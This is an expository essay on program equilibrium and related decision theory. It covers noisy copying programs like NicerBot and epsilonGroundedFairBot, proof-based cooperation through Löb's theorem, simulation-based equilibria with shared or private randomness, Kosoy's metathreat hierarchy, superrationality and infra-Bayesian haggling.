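The conditional version doesn't guarantee cooperation either. The agents might reason too poorly to notice the connection between them, or their programs might have developed too differently. Conditioning also brings back the problem of acts with probability zero, and the causal version is usually thought to do better in Troll Bridge. SMK claims only that the conditional version is preferable for someone who wants an agent to cooperate with similar opponents.

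Demski and colleagues also use conditional expectations, but they avoid the problem of probability zero without adding noise. They study when a UDT agent would not want to modify itself. Their agent may know that it follows UDT, but it doesn't yet know which acts UDT will recommend, so it can ask what would follow if it chose each one. One of their proofs needs the strong assumption that the agent knows how good its future choice will be, or overestimates it, before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move without knowing the move.

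In this model, a policy assigns one definite act to each observation, and self-modification always works. Unlike the absent-minded driver, the agent can't choose a probability for each act. It could use a coin only by observing the result, with one definite act for heads and another for tails.

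## Copying the other player except with a small probability

Two agents whose programs differ slightly may fail to cooperate if each checks whether the other runs the same algorithm. They can avoid this by responding to each other's choices instead. The simplest response is to copy the other player's choice, but if both players only copy, neither has a choice to copy. They have a starting point if each cooperates outright with a small probability and copies the rest of the time.

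### Programs that run each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses their move in an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the other's source code, which it can inspect, run or try to prove things about. If neither player could gain by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium. The earliest programs to cooperate in equilibrium did so only with exact copies of themselves, so a single extra space in one player's code would make both defect.

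A more robust program would run its opponent and copy what it does. This works if only one player does it, because the other player then does best by cooperating. If both do it, program A runs program B, which runs program A, and so on forever.

A reflective oracle removes this regress, because each program can query the oracle for the other's probabilities instead of running the other program. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong used such an oracle to design agents that would do better than the Nash equilibrium. His agent reads both players' probabilities and checks whether some small joint change would make both better off. If so, it makes its part of the change with a small probability ε. If the reported probabilities left room for such an improvement, the agent would act differently from what the oracle reported, so those probabilities can't be consistent. ε must be much larger than the oracle's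 rounding error so that rounding can't hide the change.

These agents can get stuck hunting hare in the stag hunt. A player who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does, while a player who hunts stag earns 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. If both usually hunt hare, a small joint increase in the probability of hunting stag makes both worse off, and this remains true until each hunts stag with probability 3/8.

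Jessica Taylor replied with a much simpler program, the original version of NicerBot. It cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as the other player. If the other player cooperates with probability y, NicerBot's total probability of cooperating is

x = ε + (1 − ε)y.

This is the same as 1 − x = (1 − ε)(1 − y), so NicerBot is slightly less likely to defect than the other player is. When two NicerBots meet, each would have to be less likely to defect than the other, which is impossible unless both probabilities are zero, so both always cooperate. In the stag hunt, two NicerBots would both hunt stag, and a NicerBot facing someone who always hunts hare would lose only 3ε on average.

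### A chain of simulations

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a version that needs no oracle. Someone had posted the same idea in an online comment in 2013. Oesterheld's program, epsilonGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

If both players submit this program, each run either cooperates outright, with probability ε, or simulates the other player's program. The resulting chain contains 1/ε programs on average. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20, and fewer than one chain in a hundred contains more than 100. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore cooperate every time, although each program cooperates outright only 5% of the time.

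Now suppose that an opponent cooperates with probability y. With Osborne's payoffs, it earns 1 + 2x − y, which becomes

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)y.

Cooperating costs the opponent 1, but the copying program returns 2 with probability 1 − ε. Cooperation is therefore the best choice if ε is below 1/2:

| ε | Opponent always defects | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 2 |
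| 0.25 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.50 | 2 |

Against a player who always defects, the copying program earns 1 − ε, slightly less than it would get by defecting too. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other's by b, the limit on ε is 1 − c/b. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses c = 1 and b = 3, so ε can be as high as 2/3.

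The opponent must also be unable to tell when the copying program is simulating it. Otherwise, it could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and earn 3. The copying program prevents this by giving the simulated opponent the same input that the real one receives.

### Why the noise cannot be zero

At ε = 0, the simulations never end. An oracle lets the programs finish, but they are then the matching programs whose probability of cooperating depends on the oracle. If ε is positive in even one of the two programs, every chain of simulations ends with probability 1, and the oracle equations have only one solution, in which both programs cooperate with probability 1.

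The outcome depends on what each program does when it does not copy the other. If both programs defect outright with probability ε, rather than cooperate, and otherwise copy each other, they always defect. If one cooperates outright 5% of the time and the other defects outright 5% of the time, each cooperates about half the time. If the second defects outright only 1% of the time, the first cooperates about 84% of the time and the second about 83%. Making both outright acts ten times rarer barely changes these figures, because only the ratio of their probabilities matters when both are small.

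Any positive ε is enough if the programs read or simulate each other perfectly. If they estimate each other's probabilities with some error, ε must be large compared with the error. Suppose each program's estimate of the other's probability of cooperating is one percentage point too low. The programs then cooperate with the following probabilities:

| ε | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
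| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 |

At equilibrium, each program's shortfall is (1 − ε)/ε times the error in its estimate. The shortfall is 99 times the error when ε is 0.01 and four times the error when ε is 0.2.

### Choosing an act and choosing a program

Garrabrant complains in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* that NicerBot is not a best response to itself and does not look like the product of a general decision theory. If a player chooses only an act and takes the other player's act as given, no program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be a best response.

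A player who chooses a program must consider how the other program will respond. If the opponent cooperates outright with probability ε and copies otherwise, a player does best by cooperating with certainty, which earns 2. Taylor's NicerBot cooperates with certainty against itself, so it is a best response to itself. But Garrabrant's complaint is about the version that Demski suggested exploring, which adds ε to the other player's probability of cooperating. The best response to that version is to cooperate with probability 1 − ε, which earns 2 + ε, so the complaint is correct even when the players choose programs.

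In a February 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld said that the programs in these equilibria simply do what their code says rather than maximise expected utility. The person who submits the program makes the rational choice. Oesterheld does not think anyone has settled what this choice corresponds to from the program's own point of view.

Garrabrant proposes a replacement that uses no noise. Each player receives a prediction of the other's move, followed by the other's prediction of its own move, and so on. A prediction is therefore a string of C's and D's, which may be infinite. To calculate the predictions, one picks a player at random, gives it an empty string and records its move. The other player receives that move as its prediction and responds. The first player then receives both moves, latest first, and so on forever. The long-run frequencies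 in this sequence determine how likely each prediction is.

His ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if the string is empty and otherwise copies the first letter. Two of these programs produce an endless run of cooperation. In the final result, a player receives an empty string with probability zero, but the response to an empty string is still the reason the players reach mutual cooperation rather than another outcome in which they match. If the programs defected on an empty string, they would always defect.

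A more complicated version, ProbabilisticPrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with ProbabilisticFairBot but defects against a player who always cooperates. Neither program is ever more likely to cooperate than its opponent is. Garrabrant did not know whether the method would always produce Nash equilibria in other games, because a small change in a player's strategy can change the outcome abruptly.

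A commenter raised two objections. The first was that no computer can always work out the result, because a strategy could wait to see whether some other program ever halts. The commenter thought that a provable limit on how much of the string each strategy used would solve this. The second was that real agents would have to generate the predictions themselves, and an opponent might copy if the string was finite but defect if it was infinite. The players would then need to prove that they were both following the scheme, and if they could do that, they could use the same proofs to cooperate directly.

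### Cooperating by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) use programs that prove things about each other. The simplest, often called DUPOC, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate, although this seems to require each to prove its own cooperation first. This follows from Löb's theorem, which caused trouble in the five-and-ten problem. It can be proved that the copies cooperate if their cooperation is provable, and by the theorem their cooperation is therefore provable.

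DUPOC also cooperates with epsilonGroundedFairBot. Oesterheld's proof has three steps:

1. If DUPOC can prove that the copying program cooperates, DUPOC cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, the copying program does too, whether it acts outright or copies.
3. So if the copying program's cooperation is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and both programs cooperate.

Proof-based programs don't need noise, but the designer still has to choose what the program tries to prove. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against itself by the same argument.

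No real program can search through every possible proof. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two versions of DUPOC still cooperate if they search proofs up to a sufficient length, even if their limits differ. Barasz and colleagues added a note in 2021 that versions of their own results for limited proof searches had not been proved. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof assistant Lean to check results about programs with limited proof searches. Some of these results still depend on an open question about how long the proofs must be.

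When an opponent is hard to analyse, simulating it is more practical than proving what it will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a large neural network, whose behaviour may be impossible to prove but which may still be easy to run.

PrudentBot, another proof-based program, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a player who always defects. The copying program fails a strict version of this test because it cooperates with probability ε even against such a player, so PrudentBot would defect against it. Oesterheld changes the test to require defection only with probability at least θ, and proves that the two programs cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot must accept an opponent that defects against a constant defector only 95% of the time.

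### Players who cooperate with everyone

The copying program always cooperates with a player who always cooperates, so it earns 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that he is not sure how bad this is, because an unconditional cooperator may be part of a more complicated strategy.

Suppose a player draws a whole number k with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ and submits program k. Program 0 always cooperates. Each later program cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with the program before it. An opponent that defects against program 0 gains 1 if it meets that program but loses 2 if it meets program 1, which is 1 − ε times as likely. The same calculation applies to every later program. If ε is below 1/2, the opponent does best to cooperate with every program. The limit on ε is the same as for the copying program, although here the player makes the random draw before submitting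 a program.

Oesterheld thinks the right response depends on who wrote the opponent. In a tournament, many entries may come from people who misunderstood the game, so it makes sense to look for unconditional cooperators and exploit them. An expert who submits an unconditional cooperator is more likely to be testing what the other program does.

A better program would check whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. But the opponent reads the program's code, not just its move, so it is unclear what code a defecting version should have. PrudentBot avoids this problem by checking what the opponent does against a different program, one that always defects. Oesterheld calls such tests hacky.

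### From copying to other games

The copying program works like tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld generalises this into a family of programs called epsilonGroundedPiBots, which can use any strategy for repeated two-player games that depends only on the opponent's previous move. With probability ε, the program makes the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would respond to the opponent's previous move.

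A chain of these simulations resembles a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The program is as exploitable as the repeated-game strategy it uses. Tit for tat loses a little to a permanent defector in the first round, and the copying program similarly loses a little when it cooperates instead of copying.

A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower, since the average number of simulations grows in proportion to 1/ε. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* writes the program in a few lines of Python but lists long running times as a weakness. Filan contrasted the program with the proof-based ones, which need only enough time to find a proof. Oesterheld suggested that a program could recognise another copying program and draw the length of the chain directly instead of simulating it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it could skip the draw too, because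 every chain ends in cooperation.

These programs can't use strategies that need more information, such as defecting forever after a single defection, because they would have to run several simulations, each of which would start several more. The longer 2024 version of *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* analyses a program that runs two simulations whenever it does not act without simulating. If ε is below 1/2, the program finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5% when ε = 0.05.

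Sometimes one simulation is enough, even with three players. Suppose each player can either give everyone 1, including itself, or keep 2 for itself. Each program runs one of the other two players, chosen at random, and copies its move. If one player defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability

q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

The defector gains q from its own choice and loses this amount twice, so it does not benefit from defecting if ε is at most 1/3. But copying a random player works only because the programs don't need to identify who defected first. In other games, the programs must punish one particular player without harming the rest.

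### Stopping many simulations together

Cooper and colleagues found a way for a program to run several simulations without starting an endless chain of them. They treat a randomised program as a deterministic one that reads from an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The program looks for the first number below ε. If that number is at the start of the list, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulated program then finds the same number below ε closer to the start of its list.

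The stopping point's position works like a round number in a repeated game. The program has access to what all the players would do in every earlier round, so it can use any strategy for the repeated game. A simulated program has no information about whether further rounds follow, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

The programs always finish, but the average running time can still be infinite because the number of simulations multiplies at each level. Most of these simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse the results, the average running time is finite and grows as a power of 1/ε, provided the strategies themselves are fast enough.

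### Shared randomness

If all the players read the same list of random numbers, these programs can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any average payoffs the players could achieve using a shared coin, some program equilibrium gives them those payoffs if ε is small enough. The payoffs must give each player more than the others could hold it to by punishing it.

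In the example game, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each receives 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does. One lawyer can't stop a defector, so the two honest pirates must hire lawyers at the same time.

With shared randomness, both pirates see the same simulated rounds. They can cooperate until one of them defects, and hire lawyers in every round after that. A pirate who defects from the start then averages 14ε + 9(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05, this is 9.25, so it is better to cooperate. The scheme works as long as ε is at most 1/5.

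The programs must also punish players who use private randomness, because otherwise a player could hide a random defection. Cooper and colleagues do this by checking whether a program reads its private random numbers, because there is no general way to tell whether those numbers affect its choice. Oesterheld admitted to Filan that a general ban may be too strict. For example, a player might have a good reason to choose a password at random, but the scheme would require it to use randomness that everyone can see.

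The players also have to agree on a source of randomness and how to use it. If they choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but the simulations no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game. They also lose the advantage of a shared source if they use different public ones.

### What private randomness allows

Without a shared list, each program runs its own simulations with its own random numbers. The programs still finish, but their simulations may differ. In one program's simulations, a player may defect and be punished, while in another's everyone cooperates. Oesterheld described such a simulated history as "complete fiction", because the other players' simulations need not contain anything similar.

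For the pirates, this makes cooperation impossible. Suppose one pirate defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that gives the same result in all the simulated rounds. The other two each detect this with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what the first pirate actually does. The first pirate averages at least 10.75 if they respond by hiring lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, both more than the 10 it would earn by cooperating.

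Independent punishments can still work if their effects add up. In another three-player game, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If player 2 defects, it gains 5, but player 1 can take 3 from it and player 3 can withhold another 3. Player 2's average loss is the same whether or not both punishments happen at the same time. Cooper and colleagues show that these punishments deter defection if ε is below 1/6. The original copying program can't punish this way, because player 1 has to know who defected first.

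More generally, they prove that private randomness is enough whenever each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. Their programs can then sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to.

Even with two players, one simulated choice may not give enough information. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. If player 2 keeps everything with probability q, and player 1 detects this with the same probability and keeps its money, player 2 averages

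(1 − q)(2 + 4q).

If player 2 keeps the money with probability q = 1/4, it averages $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning the money. Player 1 can remove this advantage by running player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and sending the money only if the program returns the $4 both times. Player 2's average is then (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0. The simulations finish because player 2 can submit a program that returns the money without running anything.

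Player 1 gains from taking independent samples, which the epsilon-grounded programs can't do with their list of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues therefore also study a broader class of programs, called simulationist, that get information about the other players only by running their programs. Simulationist programs may run each other any number of times, on any inputs that don't give them another way to read the code.

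Even with these programs, the pirates can't cooperate without shared randomness. A program's random numbers determine the maximum depth of its simulations. It can cooperate when this depth is small and defect when the depth is at least some number t. Another program can detect this only if its own simulations go at least one level deeper. To deter pirate 1 from defecting with probability 3/4 or more, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect at that depth, so pirate 1 must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This is impossible if t is the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with at least that probability.

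The exact set of equilibria that simulationist programs can reach with private randomness remains unknown. Oesterheld expects that proof-based programs with shared randomness could reach the full range, perhaps by combining proofs with epsilon-grounded simulation, but he knows of no paper that proves this.

Oesterheld has mixed feelings about reaching so many equilibria because, as in repeated games, many of them are bad and players may struggle to settle on a good one. He thinks programs that see less of each other's code might have fewer equilibria to choose from. In related work on programs that learn only how similar they are, he and his colleagues found conditions under which all the additional equilibria are good.

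## Treating conditional policies as moves

Programs that run each other can settle into many equilibria, some of them bad for everyone. Kosoy defined her softmax equilibria while looking for a principle that would select the good ones. She wanted to extend Douglas Hofstadter's argument about symmetric games to every game. To do this, she treated conditional policies, such as "cooperate if the other player will", as the moves of a larger game.

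### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985) invited twenty people to play a Prisoner's Dilemma by letter. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, but each player would do better by defecting, whatever the others did. Hofstadter argued that everyone should still cooperate. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without influencing each other. In the same way, he argued, an act that is rational for one player in a symmetric game is rational for all of them, so each player need only ask which act would be best if everyone chose it. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so. But fourteen of the twenty defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each.

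Hofstadter also considered letting players choose by rolling dice. In a two-player version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If both cooperate with the same probability p, each averages 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1, so randomising adds nothing. But it is essential in his Platonia Dilemma, where a player wins by being the only one to send a telegram, because nobody wins if all the players send one or none do. Twenty superrational players should each send a telegram with probability 1/20, which produces a winner about 38% of the time.

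Hofstadter argued that a player who would give in to temptation and send a telegram after rolling "don't send" never really decided to abide by the die. Similarly, a UDT agent in the Ultimatum Game refuses an unfair offer when its coin flip requires it, because following the coin is part of the policy it chose.

Hofstadter worried more about small doubts. In a game devised by his friend Bob Wolf, twenty people can each push a button for a certain $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but a single push leaves everyone who refrained with nothing. Hofstadter thought that the slightest hesitation could spread, because a player who wavers will expect the others to waver too. Yet if each of the others pushes with probability 1%, refraining still yields an average of about $826. Pushing becomes the better choice only when that probability exceeds about 11%, so the collapse he feared requires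 doubts that grow as the players think about each other.

### CDT agents that choose programs

Hofstadter's argument needs a symmetric game, because otherwise "everyone chooses the same act" may have no clear meaning. Kosoy started instead from CDT agents that can rewrite themselves. A CDT agent defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but if its opponent will read its code, it has a causal reason to rewrite itself first. She did not expect self-rewriting to fix every problem. For example, an agent that starts rewriting itself after Newcomb's predictor has inspected it is too late to affect the prediction.

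Her first version is a program game in which the programs have a fixed length and can randomise. One such program is the cliquebot, which cooperates if the opponent's code begins with the cliquebot's own code and defects otherwise. With Osborne's payoffs, two cliquebots earn 2 each. If one player switched to any other kind of program, the other player's cliquebot would defect and the player who switched would earn at most 1, so a pair of cliquebots is an equilibrium.

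The same method can also enforce worse outcomes. A p-cliquebot cooperates with its own kind with probability p and defects against everyone else. Two of them average 1 + p each, and a player who switches to another policy gets at most 1. Two players can therefore get stuck at p = 0.1, earning 1.1 each when they could have earned 2.

Letting softmax noise vanish does not remove these equilibria. Leaving the clique lowers a player's payoff by at least p, so for any p above zero, softmax players leave less and less often as the temperature falls. Kosoy believed that the method excludes a pair of programs that always defect, but did not prove it.

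She describes a p-cliquebot as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to defect against anyone who does not cooperate with probability p, the second is to defect against anyone who does not make the first threat, and so on. A tower with a top would collapse because nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat, and her metathreat hierarchy gives the tower a top.

### Moves that respond to a prediction

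At level 1 of the hierarchy, a move is a rule that receives a prediction of the other player's act, tosses m fair coins, and then cooperates or defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two numbers describe how a rule behaves:

- s is the probability that it cooperates with a predicted cooperator.
- t is the probability that it cooperates with a predicted defector.

With m coins, s and t are both multiples of 1/2ᵐ, so with two coins each can be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Several rules can share the same s and t, because a rule specifies an act for each way the coins may land.

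Kosoy adds the condition that at least one act must remain possible whatever the prediction is. In this game, the condition excludes only the rule that copies the prediction exactly (s = 1, t = 0) and the rule that always does the opposite (s = 0, t = 1). With two coins, 254 rules remain.

Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 with probability y. If both predictions are accurate, then

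x = t₁ + (s₁ − t₁)y and y = t₂ + (s₂ − t₂)x.

Two exact copiers would satisfy these equations at any x = y. Without the two excluded rules, s and t always differ by less than 1, so the equations have exactly one solution. One can also find this solution by starting with any two acts, letting each player respond repeatedly to the other's last act with fresh coins each time, and measuring the long-run frequencies.

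These are some results with two coins and Osborne's payoffs:

| Player 1 (s, t) | Player 2 (s, t) | Probabilities of cooperating | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/4 | 1, 1/4 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 1, 1/4 | 3/4, 0 | 0.57 and 0.43 | 1.29 and 1.71 |
| 1, 1/4 | 0, 0 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.75 and 1.5 |
| 3/4, 0 | 3/4, 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

With three players, repeated responses and independent probabilities can give different outcomes. Suppose each player cooperates for certain if it predicts that both others will, and with probability 1/4 otherwise. Repeated responses eventually lead to permanent cooperation. But if the players act independently, it is also consistent for each to cooperate with probability 1/3, since 1/9 + (8/9)(1/4) = 1/3. Kosoy defines the outcome using independent probabilities but argues from repeated responses that it is unique. Her argument therefore works for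 two players but fails in this example, which is not hers.

### Higher levels

A level-2 move maps a prediction of the other player's level-1 rule to a level-1 rule of one's own. Two level-2 moves produce long-run frequencies for pairs of level-1 rules, and drawing one of these pairs gives the probabilities of the acts, as before. Each further level works the same way, but the number of moves grows fast. With a single coin, there are 14 rules at level 1 and about 10³² candidates at level 2, before Kosoy's condition excludes any.

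*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, by Diffractor, compares Kosoy's hierarchy with a more familiar one, in which one player acts, another reacts, a third plans around the reaction, and so on. The familiar hierarchy works when one player is a level above the other, but it has no natural way to handle players on the same level. Kosoy's hierarchy puts the players on the same level and extends more easily to larger groups, although Diffractor adds that fairly little is known about it. Its outcomes can also be correlated, because a single draw selects both players' lower-level rules, which amounts to giving the players a shared coin.

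Nisan's *My take on higher-order game theory* shows what a player can gain by being a level above its opponent. The player commits to cooperating 51% as often as the opponent does. With Osborne's payoffs, the opponent then does best by cooperating every time, which gives it 1.02 and the committed player 2.49. But if both players make this commitment, neither ever cooperates, because both commitments can be met only if both cooperation rates are zero.

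### Kosoy's conjecture

Kosoy believed, without giving a proof, that for large m the level-1 Prisoner's Dilemma has only one zero-temperature limit. In it, both players always cooperate with a predicted cooperator, and they cooperate with a predicted defector with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Each is then a NicerBot with ε = 2⁻ᵐ, so they always cooperate with each other. With ten coins (m = 10), such an agent would be almost deterministic, since it would cooperate with a predicted defector with probability 1/1,024.

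The conjecture makes one claim about the players' policies and another about the outcome. The claim about policies is false for every m ≥ 2. The proof below is a new calculation with Osborne's payoffs and is not in Kosoy's post.

A reciprocator is a rule that always cooperates with a predicted cooperator, so that s = 1. Kosoy's condition makes t positive, so every reciprocator is a NicerBot with ε = t. Any two reciprocators therefore always cooperate with each other and earn 2 each, however forgiving they are. One reciprocator can earn more than another only against an opponent that is not a reciprocator.

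Suppose play approached the conjectured policy as the temperature fell. Any rule that is not a reciprocator would then earn less than 2. With two coins, the shortfall is at least 0.105, so at T = 0.005 a player would choose each such rule less than a billionth as often as a rule with the conjectured policy. Reciprocators' payoffs would differ from one another by far less than T, so a softmax player would choose all of them almost equally often. This contradicts the assumption that play approaches the least forgiving ones. If the players have different temperatures, the argument applies to the one with the higher temperature.

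Equal weights cannot be the limit for both players either. With two coins, there are 15 reciprocators:

| Probability of cooperating with a predicted defector | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 |

On average, they cooperate with a predicted defector with probability 8/15. An opponent who always defects therefore earns 1 + 2 × 8/15, or about 2.07, more than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With three coins it earns about 2.004. Always defecting earns 2 + 1/(2ᴺ − 1), where N = 2ᵐ, so it always earns slightly more than cooperating.

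### What the limit does select

Cooperation can still survive. When both players have the same temperature, a fixed-point argument shows that at least one zero-temperature limit consists entirely of reciprocators. As the temperature T falls, players still choose a few exploiting rules, with a total probability roughly proportional to T. This is just enough to make the less forgiving reciprocators slightly more attractive, so players shift towards them until exploitation has no advantage.

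The most successful exploiters do nearly the opposite of what copiers do, usually defecting against a predicted cooperator and cooperating with a predicted defector. With two coins, they break even when the weights on the four kinds of reciprocator in the table are about 36%, 41%, 20% and 3%. The players then always cooperate with each other, so they look completely predictable when they meet, but they would cooperate with a predicted defector about 48% of the time, compared with 25% under Kosoy's conjecture. As m increases, this figure approaches one half, while the conjectured 2⁻ᵐ approaches zero.

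Kosoy was also right that moving to level 1 undermines mutual defection. If both players always defected, the rules in play would all have t = 0 and earn exactly 1 against each other, so at least one player would again weight them almost equally. With two coins, a rule with s = 1 and t = 1/4 averages about 1.02 against that mixture, so the other player would have a reason to stop defecting. If such rules appear more often, opponents that reward cooperation do better, which makes defecting even less attractive. The same argument works for every larger m.

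These calculations leave open whether there are limits with intermediate amounts of cooperation. If there are none, mutual cooperation is the only level-1 outcome, as Kosoy believed, but the policies that produce it differ from the ones she described.

A different kind of noise could restore Kosoy's conjectured policies. Suppose each player makes a completely random move with a small fixed probability, and we let the temperature go to zero before this probability does. Reciprocators then regularly meet other rules, and the least forgiving reciprocators do best against a random rule. The conjectured policies, which are also trembling-hand perfect, appear in the limit. This shows that they can be an equilibrium under the altered rule, but not that they are the only one.

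Proper equilibrium is another possibility, which would separate reciprocators even if their payoffs differed only slightly. A rule that cooperates with almost everyone but occasionally defects against a predicted cooperator loses less payoff than any other departure from the conjectured policies. The least forgiving reciprocator does best against this rule, so Kosoy's policies form a proper equilibrium. Replacing the softmax formula alone may not be enough, since Velez and Brown note that two other models of vanishing mistakes also allow players to choose weakly dominated acts.

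### When the size of the payoffs matters

In the comments on Kosoy's post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether mutual cooperation would still be the only outcome if the payoffs changed but each player's ranking of the four outcomes stayed the same. Kosoy replied that it might not be. If a player would rather have an even chance of exploiting or being exploited than mutual cooperation, both players will want to cooperate a little less often.

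For example, suppose a lone defector earns 5 instead of 3 in Osborne's game. If both players cooperate with probability p, each averages

2p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − 2p².

Each player's expected payoff is highest at p = 3/4, where it is 2.125. Hofstadter's superrational players would therefore randomise in this version, and a pair of NicerBots that always cooperate would no longer be an equilibrium.

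Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends superrationality using only the players' rankings of the outcomes. He assumes that players correctly predict each other whatever they do, so a player who changed its act would face a different prediction. His method removes every outcome that gives a player less than it can guarantee for itself, then recalculates the guarantees from the outcomes that remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes where one player is exploited. Once only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, cooperating guarantees 2, so the method also removes mutual defection.

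The method also works in asymmetric games. In one of Fourny's examples, the Nash equilibrium pays the players 5 and 6, while his procedure leads to an outcome that pays them 6 and 8. In some games the procedure leaves no outcome, but when it leaves one, that outcome is unique and Pareto optimal. Fourny also excludes mixed strategies and requires each player to have a strict preference between any two outcomes. His theory therefore cannot recommend rolling dice in the Platonia Dilemma or using three-to-one odds in the altered Prisoner's Dilemma.

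### A decision procedure in two stages

Kosoy wanted the level-1 game to describe how an agent might reason, as well as how programs might be chosen for it. She suggested a procedure with two stages:

1. The agent estimates how well it would do if it selected each level-1 rule. It then selects one pseudorandomly, with the probabilities that softmax gives.
2. The agent predicts the other player's act and applies the rule it selected. It now has so much more computing power that it can be certain which rule the other player selected in the first stage.

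The pseudorandom choice in the first stage again keeps the agent's estimates well defined, and the extra computing power in the second stage lets the players respond to each other. Demski later suggested choosing a policy with an early market and carrying it out with a later one, which divides the work in much the same way.

Kosoy did not think her procedure was entirely natural, because it requires the agent to know which events are its opponent's acts. She hoped that a more general theory could do without this knowledge. Another problem is that, by the calculations above, the first stage would not select the nearly deterministic NicerBot at a low temperature, because the agent would have almost no reason to prefer it to more forgiving rules.

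Kosoy left open whether the set of outcomes stops changing at high enough levels, and whether the outcomes there, or even at level 1, are always Pareto optimal. She also did not know which policies players would choose in the Prisoner's Dilemma above level 1. She asked whether a shared coin would change anything at high levels, and thought that moving to a higher level could probably replace the coin.

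In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski doubted that separate UDT agents could coordinate, but mentioned that hierarchies of this kind might work for agents that learn when to behave updatelessly.

### Haggling in repeated games

Kosoy later looked for Pareto-optimal play in a different way. In infra-Bayesian haggling, agents play the same game many times and gradually lower their demands until both can get what they expect. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of uncertainty in which a hypothesis may describe some features of the world and leave others unspecified. The agent judges a plan by the worst result the hypothesis allows.

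Each agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about how the others will respond to its acts. It adopts a promising one and plays the best policy for it. If the others do something that the hypothesis rules out, the agent discards it and tries another. One hypothesis allows every response, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. If any hypothesis in the set is true, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least as high as that hypothesis guarantees. Unlike the guarantees for agents with reflective oracles, this guarantee does not require the agents to share an oracle or start with the same beliefs.

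In Osborne's Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start with hypotheses under which they can usually defect while the other cooperates. Each demands a payoff of nearly 3, and neither gets it. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, they should eventually reach hypotheses under which both mostly cooperate. If one lowers its demands slightly faster, the other will probably exploit it some of the time. If one lowers them much faster, it may settle for a payoff of 1, and mutual defection is then the most likely result.

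Two agents with compatible demands must also start cooperating at the same time. Haggling relies on "password hypotheses", each of which predicts that the others will cooperate after the agent plays a certain sequence of acts, as long as the agent then does its own part. If both agents consider enough of these hypotheses, with sequences of different lengths, they may eventually finish their sequences together. Their acts are then correlated over time without a coin.

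The developers conjecture that play in two-player games settles into either a nearly Pareto-optimal result or one where one agent receives only what it could have guaranteed for itself while the other responds as well as it can. Kosoy has said that every two-player game has a Pareto-optimal haggling equilibrium, but that she does not know whether this holds for games with more players.

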